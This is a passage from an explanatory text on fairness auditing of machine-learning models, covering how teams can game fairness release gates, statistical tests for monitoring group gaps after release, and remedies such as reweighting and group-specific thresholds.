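A team can pass more directly by tuning to the audit data. Suppose it selects 19 of the 41 men in its audit set, then chooses a separate cutoff for women that selects 9 of the 20. The team chose that cutoff to bring the measured DPD down to 0.01, but the gap among new patients could easily be 0.1 or more. The same thing happens more slowly when developers see the result of every audit and keep whichever changes improved it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it has reached the modeller.

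*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system designed to limit this. The system tests accuracy, but fairness tests have the same problem. One team holds the test data and sets the conditions, while another builds the models. The system calculates how much test data the conditions require and raises an alarm when the developers have used up their permitted tries. The first team then supplies new test data, and the developers can use the old set for their own experiments.

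The amount of test data needed depends on what the developers learn from the results. To check 32 versions of a model to within 5 percentage points of accuracy, with 99.99% reliability, the system needs 2,536 labelled examples if the developers never see the results. If they see a pass or fail each time, it needs 6,279, because 32 results can lead them down any of 2³² paths. If they hear about each failure but the test set is retired after the first pass, the system again needs only 2,536 examples, though the set may not last for all 32 versions.

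The same formulas can give a rough sample size for a fairness test. To estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates to within 0.05 across 32 versions, with 99% reliability, a team would need about 7,000 people in each group if it hid the results and about 22,000 if it revealed them. These sizes are enough even in the worst case, and most teams could manage with fewer, but they show how much more data a gate needs than a single audit.

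Retiring the audit set after a pass works well for a release gate, because passes should be much rarer than attempts. Developers still need to know what to fix, so they should have their own data with group labels to measure gaps as often as they like. The team should record the number of failed attempts in the audit log, since a pass on the ninth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. For an important release, the team can also keep a second audit set that nobody touches until a model has passed on the first set.

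Outside auditors face a related problem when a company keeps changing the model they are testing. Narla cites Ajarra and Basu (2026), who derive how many labelled samples an auditor needs to check for equal selection rates in this situation, and which updates do not affect those rates.

### Other ways to game a gate

A team can also pass by changing the test. It can merge a small group into a larger one, switch to a toolkit with a more lenient formula, or raise the limit the day before a release. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* recommends requiring a written justification for any change to a limit after the team has set it. Keeping the policy file under version control records such changes, but someone has to check the file's history to notice them.

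A team can also exploit the metric without changing the test. Himmelreich and colleagues object that demographic parity can reward predictions the team knows are wrong. If the bank approves too few applicants in one group, it can lower the DPD by approving more of them at random, including people it expects to default. Requiring a minimum accuracy or limiting error rates makes this harder, as does checking whether the gap closed because one group gained approvals or because the other lost them.

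A gate can also give a team a reason to keep a group small in the data. A fairness measure by Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, because estimates for small groups are unreliable. With a limit of 0.01, even the largest possible gap would pass for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues show that collecting more data on such a group can turn a pass into a fail without any change in how the model treats it. A gate that skips groups below a minimum size creates the same incentive, unless it sends skipped groups to a person for review.

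### Many groups at once

Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a gap. With 10 independent tests of a fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. With the 40 combinations of sex, race and age band from the earlier example, it is 87%. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a European case in which a few attributes, including ethnicity and nationality, produce 2,592 groups.

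Demographic parity difference (DPD) is especially sensitive to chance because it compares the highest selection rate with the lowest. With 10 groups of 100 people, all with a true selection rate of 0.5, chance alone produces an average DPD of about 0.15, three times the 0.05 limit. The average rises as the team adds groups, so a limit that suits two groups will block nearly every model when there are ten.

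The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 40 groups, each test must reach a z statistic of about 3.2 instead of 1.96. This restores the overall 5% rate but makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. A gate that blocks a release only when a gap is shown to be large will therefore miss more unfair models.

Under the strict rule, every group has to pass, so adding groups does not make it easier to release an unfair model, and the team does not need to correct for testing many groups. But each added group makes it more likely that a fair model will be blocked. If a fair model has an 80% chance of passing for each of 10 groups, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing for all of them.

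Very small groups also need different calculations. Fairlearn can produce bootstrap intervals, which estimate a margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that these intervals are unreliable when samples are extremely small, and argues for tests that adapt to group size. If a model selects none of the five people in a group, for example, every resample also contains no selections, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero and the gate would treat a very uncertain estimate as exact.

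This is another reason to let only the results for a few large groups, chosen in advance, block a release, and to send the other results to a reviewer. If the same small group has the worst results in several releases in a row, each tested on new audit data, chance is a poor explanation even if no single test was conclusive.

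## Monitoring group gaps after release

A release gate tests a model on stored applications, but live applications may differ from these if the bank opens in a new region or changes its application form. The bank may also retrain the model. Monitoring measures the gap between groups on live decisions so that the team can notice fairness drift, a change in that gap over time.

### What overall figures hide

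Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the model's accuracy for that group falls from 90% to 70%. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, which could look like ordinary variation. If accuracy for everyone else rises to 92.2% at the same time, overall accuracy stays at about 90%. Narla describes a credit model that passes its audit at launch and is equally accurate six months later, although its demographic parity difference (DPD) has grown past the limit that would have blocked its release.

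Ordinary drift tests compare recent inputs with the training data. They usually pool everyone, so they can miss a change in a small group. If incomes fall by half a standard deviation in a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the average for all applicants falls by only a twentieth of one. Running the tests separately for each group solves that problem, but they still can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs, such as a newly trained model. A drift alarm also doesn't mean that any gap between groups has changed.

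Input checks are still useful as an early warning. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a lender that made the age question on its loan form optional. The monitoring service flagged the change in the incoming data without waiting for any loan to default. A team that gets such a warning can check whether one group leaves the question blank more often.

### What to log

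| Logged for each application | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Matching the decision with group labels and later outcomes |
| Model version and threshold | Seeing whether a gap grew after an update |
| Score and the model's decision | Calculating selection rates and comparing scores |
| Final decision | Seeing whether staff override the model more often for one group |
| Applications the model never scored | Seeing whether one group drops out earlier, for example at an identity check |

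SageMaker is Amazon's cloud service for building and running models. Its monitor saves each request and the model's response, and customers add an identifier to every request. When the true outcome becomes known, they upload it with the same identifier, and a scheduled job joins the two records. Nigenda and colleagues report that saving the data raised processor and memory use by less than 1%, so logging overhead is a weak reason not to use a monitor.

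The monitoring job can use the same identifier to attach protected attributes from a table with restricted access. If the team estimates those attributes from names and addresses, errors in the estimates carry over to the monitor. The team should also track how many applicants have no group label. If the share who state their race falls from 60% to 40%, the measured gap can change even if the bank treats everyone as before.

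### How long a window to use

A monitor usually calculates the gap over a window, such as the past four weeks. A short window contains few people, and a long one reacts slowly. Suppose the bank gets 400 applications a week, 40 of them from the smaller group, and approves about half. The last column of the table shows how long the measured gap takes to pass 0.10 if the true gap jumps from 0.02 to 0.12, leaving random variation aside:

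| Window | People from the smaller group | 95% margin for the gap | Weeks to pass 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | ±0.16 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 160 | ±0.08 | 4 |
| 13 weeks | 520 | ±0.05 | 11 |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | ±0.02 | 42 |

Averaging over the model's whole history is even worse. If the gap was 0.02 for a year before the jump, the running average takes four more years to reach 0.10. A team can use both a short window to catch large failures and a long one to catch small ones.

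The monitor should normally use the same metric and groups as the release gate so that the two results are comparable. It should also show each group's selection rate. If the demographic parity difference (DPD) grows only because different people are applying, the bank may still need to act, but retraining may not help.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

DPD needs only the model's decisions, but EOD also needs the true outcomes. A bank that counts a loan as bad once it is 90 days late has to wait months for those outcomes. If the bank labels each loan after a year, a fault that begins in January won't show up in the error rates until the following January, after the model has decided on a year's applications.

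The team should batch loans by decision date and wait until every loan in a batch has had its full year before measuring outcomes. Defaults can appear early, but nobody can confirm that a loan is good until the year is over. A monitor that uses outcomes as they come in would overstate the share of bad loans at first, and more so for a group whose applications have recently increased.

The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate the true positive rate (TPR) from its own records. In the first example, the bank approved 380 of the 1,000 applicants in group 2, and 240 of those approved repaid. The TPR is 240 divided by the number of applicants who would have repaid, including any among the 620 refused. It would be 1 if none of the 620 would have repaid, and 0.28 if all of them would have. The true figure in the example is 0.80.

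After the delay, the bank can measure the share of approved borrowers in each group who repay. If one group's approved borrowers repay more often than another's, the bank may be holding that group to a higher standard, or the group may contain more safe borrowers.

The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approves 5% of the 620, it makes 31 extra loans, and each of those borrowers represents 20 refused applicants. If 3 of the 31 repay, the bank estimates that 60 of the 620 would have repaid, which gives a TPR of 0.80. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, and 28 of the extra loans go unpaid. A larger bank would get a better estimate, but someone has to decide whether it is acceptable to lend to people who will probably default.

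Another approach is to compare scores, which need no outcomes. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, built an early monitoring system on this idea. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest and cuts them into equal bins, such as tenths. For each bin b it then calculates

difference in bin b = mean score of group 1 in bin b − mean score of group 2 in bin b

The system compares the scores of the lowest-scoring tenth of women with those of the lowest-scoring tenth of men, then does the same for each higher tenth. This can reveal a gap that doesn't appear at the current cutoff. In one of the paper's illustrations, 95% of both groups get a positive prediction at one cutoff, but at a slightly stricter one the rates fall to 60% for one group and 90% for the other. A bank that monitored only demographic parity difference (DPD) would discover this gap only after raising its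 cutoff. The system also identifies the input features that contribute most to a difference.

Ghosh and colleagues go too far in treating a widening gap between groups' scores as a sign of unfairness, since the groups' actual chances of repaying may have moved apart too. They also demonstrated their system on synthetic data, so how often it would catch a real problem is unknown.

### The alarm rule and who gets the alarm

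A simple rule raises an alarm whenever the measured gap passes the limit. With only 40 people a week from the smaller group, chance alone would often set it off. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Bias drift for models in production* describes a more cautious rule. In its example, the team allows a difference in selection rates between −0.1 and 0.1. Every two days, a monitoring service calculates a confidence interval for the difference and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside that range.

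This is the optimist's rule from release gates, and it too can miss large gaps when a group is small. At the bank with 40 people a week from the smaller group, a weekly check would raise an alarm only if the measured gap exceeded about 0.26. The dashboard should therefore show the interval, and report "too few to test" when the interval is wider than the allowed range.

Nigenda and colleagues tested the procedure on US census data by drawing 100 samples at each of several sizes and counting the alarms. The true gap was 0.199. With about 2,000 people, the procedure was almost always right, whether or not the allowed range included the true gap. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time in the easier cases and slightly less often in the case between them. The researchers chose a sample size of 200. At that size, up to a fifth of the checks on a gap within the allowed range could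 raise false alarms, which is a lot for a service that can run every hour. The gap in this test was a difference in recorded incomes, not in a model's predictions, so the test shows how the statistics behave but gives little evidence about how well the procedure detects a change in a live model.

Amazon added this bias monitoring in December 2020 and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces this for the component that calculates the bias metrics, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* does so for the monitor itself. Existing customers can continue using it, but Amazon plans no new features. It advises others to calculate the metrics on a schedule with their own code, and publishes example designs. The calculation is easy, but a team that writes its own code also has to choose the alarm rule, which is harder.

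Alarms in such systems typically go to the engineers who keep the service running. They can restore the previous version within minutes, which is the right response if an update broke the data format. They are less well placed to judge whether a gap of 0.08 in approvals matters. The alarm should therefore also go to the person named in the policy file for overrides, with the counts for each group, the interval, the model version and the date the gap began to grow. The monitor should raise a separate alarm when it stops working, for example because the group labels no longer arrive.

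### Testing every week

Suppose the bank tests for a gap once a week at the usual 5% level, on that week's applicants. Even if the model is perfectly fair, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

A team that gets constant false alarms will stop reading them. With the Bonferroni correction, each weekly test would need a z statistic of about 3.3 to raise an alarm. But the team would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and monitoring has no planned end. The team could instead allocate half of the 5% false-alarm probability to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but by the tenth week the test needs a z statistic of about 4.1, so the monitor becomes less sensitive the longer it runs.

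### A test that allows constant checking

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the team looks at it. It imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the model favours one group. Applicants arrive in pairs, one from each group. Before each pair, the gambler chooses a stake λ using only earlier results. After the two decisions, where Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

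1 + λ × (Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂)

With a stake of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% if the bank approves only the applicant from group 1, and shrinks by 20% if it approves only the one from group 2. Otherwise it stays the same. If the bank approves both groups at the same rate, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Because this bound holds over the whole run of pairs, the team can check after each pair and stop at any time.

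If the approval rates are 50% and 30%, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 100 pairs with a constant stake of 0.2. If they are 50% and 45%, it takes about 1,200 pairs even with the best constant stake, 0.1. Collecting that many would take 30 weeks at the bank with 40 applicants a week from the smaller group. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the method adjusts it between −0.5 and 0.5 as results come in. The team can also compare batch averages instead of single pairs, which uses more of the larger group's data.

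Most teams want to know whether the gap exceeds a limit, not whether it is exactly zero. Chugg and colleagues handle this with two gamblers, one betting on each group. With a limit of 0.05, the first gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂ − 0.05)

and the second's by the same expression with the groups swapped. The alarm comes when either reaches 40. The time this takes grows roughly with 1 ÷ (true gap − limit)², so against a limit of 0.05, a true gap of 0.07 takes about six times as long to detect as one of 0.10.

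Anyone who programs this version should keep the stakes at zero or above. The range printed in the paper includes negative stakes, and a negative stake turns the subtracted 0.05 into a steady profit when the groups have equal approval rates. A literal implementation could therefore flag a perfectly fair model.

The test also works on unevenly collected data, such as the bank's random sample of refused applicants. It gives more weight to kinds of people who are underrepresented in the sample. But every kind of applicant must have some chance of being sampled, and a bank that never lends below its threshold doesn't meet that condition.

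Chugg and colleagues replayed three stored datasets, on credit defaults, US incomes and health insurance, as if predictions were arriving live. They compared their betting test with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches. Without a correction, the repeated tests sometimes flagged fair models more than half of the time. The halving correction described above made them slow to detect unfair models. The betting test's false-alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit, and at any given false-alarm rate the test was almost always the fastest to detect unfair models. It also did better than the corrected tests in an experiment where an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. The researchers didn't compare it with other sequential tests, and a replay leaves out late outcomes and missing group labels. The method doesn't guarantee an alarm for a gap that opens and then closes.

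An outside auditor may have to pay or ask permission for each decision it examines. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) presents a test for that situation. The test draws cases one at a time from a fixed pool and is designed to use as few cases as possible to decide whether the gap between groups exceeds a set tolerance. If the system returns scores as well as decisions, the auditor can also use the scores, but a gap in scores only roughly indicates a gap in decisions.

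### Intervals that hold at every moment

A team may prefer a running estimate of the gap rather than a yes-or-no alarm. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) update an interval for the gap after every decision, in less than a millisecond. The interval can be pointwise or uniform. A pointwise 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment, while a uniform one has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment, including all future ones.

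The ordinary margins of error in this section are pointwise. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a pointwise monitor that runs forever is almost certain to be wrong at least once, which is the same problem as with the 52 weekly tests. A pointwise interval is fine for a report read once, but an alarm that checks the interval continuously needs a uniform interval, which is wider.

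Henzinger and colleagues assume that the system doesn't change while the monitor runs. Their intervals narrow as decisions accumulate, but after an update the intervals would mix decisions from the old and new models, so the team should restart the monitor with every new version. Missing outcomes also limit what the monitor can check. In their lending example, checking whether creditworthy applicants in both groups have the same chance of a loan requires knowing who would repay.

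Cano and colleagues distinguish between what a team can know through monitoring and what it has to assume. The team can calculate the gap in past decisions directly, without statistical inference. If the bank approved 52% of men and 45% of women last month, the gap those applicants experienced was exactly 0.07. The team needs intervals when it wants to know whether the model would produce the same gap among other applicants. It cannot know what will happen in the long run without making assumptions, because a process can behave one way for any length of time and then change.

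### Adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method for noticing a small change that persists. Narla applies it to DPD. At each step the monitor compares the measured DPD with a reference level of 0.11, made up of a conventional limit of 0.10 and a slack of 0.01, and updates a score:

new score = old score + DPD − 0.11, or 0 if that is negative

The alarm sounds when the score passes 0.10. A steady DPD of 0.13 adds 0.02 at each step. After five steps the score is exactly 0.10, and the sixth takes it to 0.12 and raises the alarm. Larger gaps take less time:

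| Steady DPD | Added at each step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 or less | 0 | Never |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | 11th step |
| 0.13 | 0.02 | 6th step |
| 0.16 | 0.05 | 3rd step |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 1st step |

These settings don't guarantee a low rate of false alarms. At the bank with 40 applicants a week from the smaller group, a fair model will have a DPD above 0.21 in about 1.2% of weeks by chance, and one such week is enough to trigger an alarm. Over a year of weekly steps, that alone gives a 46% chance of a false alarm. With four-week steps the risk almost disappears, but a steady DPD of 0.13 then takes 24 weeks to detect. A team should run simulations with its own group sizes before adopting someone else's settings.

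Narla tested the monitor on 21 model-dataset pairs after adjusting each model with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. The simulation then moved the demographic parity difference (DPD) linearly 60% of the way back to its value before the adjustment.

- Nine pairs raised an alarm within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their DPD below 0.10.
- Five met the limit at first and raised an alarm seven or eight steps into the simulated shift.
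- Seven never raised an alarm.

The first result is the most useful. One of the nine was an income model whose DPD had fallen from 0.290 to 0.193. An audit comparing only before and after would have recorded an improvement, but a monitor with a fixed limit flagged the model almost immediately. A release gate with the same limit would have caught it before release.

The other two results are weaker evidence than the counts suggest. The five pairs that raised an alarm during the shift all use the same law school data. Of the seven that raised no alarm, six had a DPD below 0.10 even before the adjustment, so the simulated shift could never reach the limit and the monitor was right not to raise one. In the seventh, a model of student performance, the DPD rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 just as the simulation ended. If it had stayed there, an alarm would have followed within six steps. The monitor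 therefore behaved as its arithmetic implies on gaps that Narla had constructed. Narla reports that "no production drift was observed", so the study offers no evidence about how often live models drift or whether CUSUM would detect the drift in time.

### Writing a fairness rule in one line

Programming a monitor by hand invites mistakes, especially when it has to keep track of windows and late outcomes. FairMon, the tool by Baumeister and colleagues, uses a specification language called RTLola, in which a rule looks much like its mathematical definition. A demographic parity rule for the bank might read:

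```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: group1, over: 90d)
          - approved.prob(given: group2, over: 90d)) > 0.05
```

FairMon evaluates the rule as decisions arrive, plots the values and marks each violation in red. If the rule doesn't specify a window, the tool averages over the whole history and reacts very slowly. In its example on COMPAS scores, FairMon has to establish whether each defendant reoffended within two years before it can calculate a true positive rate. The rule for this once took 30 lines, and new operators for probabilities cut it to 13.

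For sparse data, the rule can include a weighted starting guess for each rate, which works roughly like adding imaginary applicants. This prevents an alarm after the first three decisions. If both groups have the same starting guess, the guess also pulls their estimates together and can hide a real gap in a small group for a while. The rule still compares an estimate directly with a limit, without a margin of error, so it would raise many false alarms on a small stream of decisions.

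Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to monitor a company's real decisions from the outside. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. The researchers took the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025 and measured the daily share of moderation that was automated in different languages. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German, it varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it came close to 100% at weekends.

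The researchers suggest that the store may have too few moderators fluent in some languages and may rely too much on automation for those languages. People who review German content may work mainly on weekdays, which would fit the weekend pattern, though nothing in the data confirms this. The figures show who or what made each decision, not whether it was correct, so they can't establish that speakers of any language got worse treatment. But they show that an outsider can monitor a large platform when the law requires it to publish its decisions.

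### Models that keep changing

When a gap grows after an update, the cause may be the new model or the new applicants. The team can keep running the old model in the background, without using its decisions, and compare the two models on the same applicants. If the old model's gap has grown just as much, the update isn't the cause.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used simulations to measure how much the gap in true or false positive rates differed between an updated model and its frozen original. They found that the margin of error depends heavily on how the auditor calculates it. In one setting, with 1,250 people per reporting period, 95% intervals calculated with one common method contained the true difference 92.2% of the time, while those from another standard method did so only 84.55% of the time. Switching methods could help in other settings, so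 a team can't assume that the method that did better here is always the right choice. It should treat a result near the limit as undecided.

An outside auditor has a harder task because the company may replace the model before the audit is finished. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes how the auditor can account for this in advance. The company supplies a sample of the current model's decisions and names the type of model it may switch to, such as random forests. The auditor estimates the current DPD and then looks for models of the new type with the same DPD. The company can switch to any of these without changing the audited result.

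The amount of data this takes depends on how many different patterns of group treatment the new type of model can produce. Ajarra and Basu define a measure of this, which is never larger than the usual measure of how hard a type of model is to train. If it is infinite, no amount of data is enough. For a finite list of candidate models, their formula for finding one that matches is

n ≈ (18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8 × number of models ÷ δ)

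where ε is the permitted error and δ the chance of exceeding it. For 1,000 candidates, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that gives about 86,000 decisions if one takes the constants at face value. Measuring one known model's DPD to within 0.05 takes only about 770 people in each group. The bank could supply that many decisions by running the model on old applications, because the method needs no repayment records.

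The paper's experiments replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, on COMPAS data and on student grades. According to the paper's text, the error in the estimated gap stayed below 0.005, but its table for 1,000 samples lists errors of 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data. An error of 0.023 would matter if the limit on the gap were 0.05. The guarantee also assumes that the applicant population stays the same, so even an approved replacement needs monitoring after release.

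### Changing decisions as they happen

A fairness shield changes decisions, whereas a monitor only warns people. The shield tracks the running rate of positive decisions and flips some new ones to keep the rate within a target range. Older shields start intervening abruptly at the edge of the range. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) designed one that flips decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the past decisions become more unequal. Their main example is an online platform that shares advertising space between two companies. In lending, a shield would approve or refuse some applicants because of how the bank had treated earlier ones, which would be much harder to justify to them and might break the law.

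## Responding to a failed check: adjusting, retraining or withdrawing a model

A fairness shield changes single decisions, but most teams respond to a failed check by finding out why the model failed and then changing the model. It helps to agree on the order of work beforehand:

1. Confirm the measurement. Rerun the audit from the saved files, and check that the group labels arrived, that each group was large enough and that nobody changed the metric.
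2. Limit the harm in the meantime. If the gap is large and the decisions are hard to reverse, restore the previous version or pass the cases to staff.
3. Locate the cause.
4. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
5. Re-test on people whose records played no part in finding or fitting the remedy.
6. Release the repaired model or withdraw it.

Checking group sizes first can greatly change the result a team has to respond to. One of Narla's models, trained on COMPAS data, had an EOD of 1.000, the worst possible value, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the EOD to 0.296, which is still large but reflects a gap between groups that the team can measure.

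### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a data feed has broken, the team should fix the feed, because retraining would only fit the model to the broken data. If the fairness gap appeared with an update, restoring the previous version is usually the quickest fix. If the model predicts the wrong thing, such as health costs instead of health needs, it will still rank people in the wrong order after the thresholds are changed.

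A model can fail a check because the applicants have changed, even if the model behaves as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, a 2026 paper, shows that when only the groups' base rates change, the DPD can drift while the EOD stays the same. If a bank's DPD has grown but its error rates have held steady, the bank should therefore look at who is applying before retraining the model.

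A decline may also affect only some people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, a small difference that could hide a large one among certain patients. Their method first tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost too much performance. It then tests whether the loss arose because the mix of people has changed or because similar people now have different outcomes, and looks for a few variables that explain it. Singh and colleagues report that corrections designed with the method's help improved performance on real data. The method defines subgroups by the features it analyses, so it could easily miss a decline among women if those features include neither sex nor a close proxy for it.

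### Reweighting and constrained training

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. A standard formula gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both

In the first loan example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 300 of the 1,000 in group 2 would repay, or 40% overall. Repayers in group 2 make up 15% of all applicants, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33, and defaulters in group 2 get 0.86. In group 1, repayers get 0.8 and defaulters get 1.2. After weighting, 40% of each group repays, so the model no longer learns that one group is riskier. Hossain and colleagues did something similar with their heart-disease data.

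This makes sense if the team believes that past records understate how many people in group 2 would repay. If the records are accurate, the weights distort the repayment rates the model learns, and its scores become less reliable. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found that reweighting made a model that flags abusive comments better at ranking them above harmless comments that mention an identity group. But it also roughly tripled the gaps in calibration error between comments that mention such groups and other comments, to about 0.23 for mentions of white or Black people.

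Constrained training builds the fairness requirement into the model's objective. A simple version minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the team will give up for a smaller gap. According to *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), such methods can achieve good trade-offs, but changing λ typically means an expensive retraining.

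A team can also train the same kind of model many times and keep a version with a small disparity. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that disparity varies substantially between retrainings, even when training includes a fairness constraint. As with repeated attempts to pass a release gate, the team should test the chosen model on separate data.

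### Separate thresholds and levelling down

Group-specific thresholds leave the model alone and change only the cutoff. They are cheap, and they work on a supplier's model as long as it returns scores. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with calibrated scores:

| Score | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 150 |
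| 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 500 |

With a cutoff of 0.7 for everyone, the bank approves 500 people in group 1 and 300 in group 2. It can bring the DPD to 0 by lowering the cutoff for group 2 or by raising the one for group 1:

| Cutoffs for groups 1 and 2 | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | DPD | EOD | Approved applicants who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 500 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 150 |
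| 0.7 and 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.09 | 250 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0.04 | 90 |

The last row is an example of levelling down. The bank turns away 200 more people in group 1, of whom 140 would have repaid, and no one else in group 2 gets a loan. Yet this option has the best fairness scores in the table and the fewest defaults, so an automatic search for the smallest gap would choose it. The team can prevent this by comparing each group's approvals and error rates before and after the change, and by rejecting remedies that close a gap only by making one group worse off.

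Levelling down can happen in training too. The comment-flagging study also tried a method that concentrates on whichever group the model performs worst on. This removed the measurable calibration gaps but left the model about equally unreliable for everyone. The calibration error for comments that mention no identity group rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

Separate thresholds also create a legal problem, since two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. In US hiring, Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on several similar grounds, which makes separate cutoffs by race or sex very risky. Reweighting and constrained training use group labels to build the model, but the finished model doesn't need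 them. This avoids setting different cutoffs for different groups, but may not remove the legal risk.

Lowering the cutoff for everyone is legally simpler. With a common cutoff of 0.5, the bank in the example approves 700 people in one group and 500 in the other. The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but the DPD is still 0.20, and defaults more than double to 350.

### Threshold adjustment in eight evaluations

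Narla tested separate thresholds on an unusually wide range of data. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, school grades and a benchmark collection. They rest on seven data sources, because two of them use the same law school records. In each, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer adjusted two or three types of model to equalise the groups' positive rates, which gave 21 pairs of model and dataset:

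| DPD before the adjustment | Pairs | DPD improved | DPD worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Counting the law school data only once changes the first row to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

Narla concludes that a team should measure the gap before adjusting a model, because adjustment can harm one that is already nearly fair. The advice is sensible, but the last row is weak evidence for it. One of the three worsened pairs went from 0.018 to 0.019, and the largest increase was from 0.009 to 0.031. A gap close to zero has little room to shrink, so almost any disturbance will widen it.

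The five failures in the first row turned out to be measurement problems. Four came from the COMPAS and income data, where a few tiny groups had the highest or lowest selection rate. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, the adjustment narrowed the gap for all six models on those two datasets, bringing the total to 13 of 14.

The last exception was a random forest that predicted pupils' maths results, whose DPD rose from 0.235 to 0.363. ThresholdOptimizer had fitted its thresholds to the same pupils the model was trained on. A random forest can almost memorise its training data, and this one classified every training record correctly, so its scores for those pupils were a poor guide to its scores for new ones. With thresholds fitted to a held-out quarter of the training data, the DPD fell to 0.007. If the test set was a fifth of the 395 pupils, as it was for the larger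 datasets, it held only about 79 people, and chance could have strongly affected both figures. However, for the logistic regression and gradient boosting models on the school and health-care data, the held-out design gave smaller improvements than the original design.

Any fall in DPD counts as "improved" in this tally. Even with the tiny groups removed, DPD ended between 0.163 and 0.200 for the three COMPAS models and between 0.078 and 0.177 for the three income models. Only one of the six would pass a limit of 0.1.

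### The Lending Club result

The consumer loans came from Lending Club, an online lender, and the groups were quarters of the income range. Here a positive prediction is a prediction that the borrower will default. Before the adjustment, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter 2.78 times as often as those in the highest, although they defaulted only 1.44 times as often. Afterwards the ratio of flagging rates was 0.97, close to parity.

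However, the adjustment also raised the rates behind the ratio. The model had predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers in any quarter. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every quarter, twice the 20% who actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would have turned away at least ten times as many people, including people with low incomes. Predicted defaults on the farm loans also rose, from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, compared with an actual rate of 5%.

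The parity requirement may not be the main reason. The original models used the default cutoff of 0.5, while Narla had ThresholdOptimizer maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on defaulters and on repayers. For a calibrated score, the cutoff that maximises balanced accuracy equals the base rate, here 0.20. Even without a fairness constraint, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.20 would flag many more borrowers. Narla acknowledges that the comparison changes two things at once and that the study has no baseline to separate their effects.

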